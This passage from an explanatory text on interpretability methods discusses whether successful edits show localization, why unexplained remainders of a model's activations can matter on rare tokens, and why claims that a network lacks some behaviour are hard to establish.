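If locating and editing are different questions, a successful edit is also poor evidence that researchers have found the right location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this on a method that makes a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The method chooses the heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. Editing random heads the same way had much less effect, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

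Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for a given set of heads. With this method, editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and about as well as training the whole model to be truthful. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five could each produce the full effect alone, and none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

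The experiment covers one model and one behaviour. An optimised edit may also create a new mechanism instead of using one the model already has, and a researcher can't tell which happened from the edit's success alone.

### What the explanation leaves out

Most explanations leave a remainder, such as the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. This remainder can matter a lot on rare tokens even if removing it barely changes the model's average loss, which researchers often take as a sign that it is unimportant. If removing it raises the loss by 5 on one token in 10,000 and has no effect on the rest, the average loss rises by 0.0005. From a starting loss of 3, that is an increase of less than 0.02%, too small to notice even if those tokens are the reason for studying the model. Nanda's worry about incomplete descriptions of neurons is a version of this problem.

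The parts left out of the Docstring circuit clearly can matter. In seven of the circuit's ten worst cases in the main experiment, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had patched in activations from the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit's top answer in all seven was "file", although the clean prompts didn't contain that word. Something outside the circuit therefore supplied an answer and overrode the circuit's own. Since the activations came from a different prompt, this doesn't show that the outside parts have much influence on an ordinary run.

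### Claims of absence

A researcher can show that some part of a network does X by finding one such part and testing it well, even if the rest of the network is unexplained. Showing that no part does X requires ruling out every part, including combinations of parts and features that aren't aligned with any neuron or head, on every relevant input. An unexplained remainder is therefore a much bigger problem for a claim of absence, because something in it could do X.

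A search may find nothing because X isn't there or because the researcher used the wrong inputs. Friedman and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so experiments with simple bars and grids could never have revealed what these neurons do. Dividing the network into parts that are too small can also hide X, as happened when Wu and colleagues tested the S-inhibition heads in layer 8 one at a time.

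More testing helps, but only up to a point. If X never occurs on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, one can be 95% confident that it occurs on less than about 0.3% of prompts of that kind, which could still be up to about 3,000 in a million. This estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt, such as ones containing a rare phrase that triggers X.

A negative result is more convincing if the same search would have found X had it been there. Researchers can check this by training a network to do X and running the search on it, much as Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect separate mechanisms. Even if the search passes this check, the network under study could still do X in a way that the search can't detect.

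The guarantees of Hadad and colleagues come closer to supporting a claim of absence, because they cover every input in a range. If a circuit passes while both the input and the patched activations vary, replacing the activations outside it with any others that the range can produce changes the output by at most δ. But this guarantee covers only effects on the output, so a part outside the circuit could still compute X without using it on those inputs, and X could affect the output on inputs outside the range.
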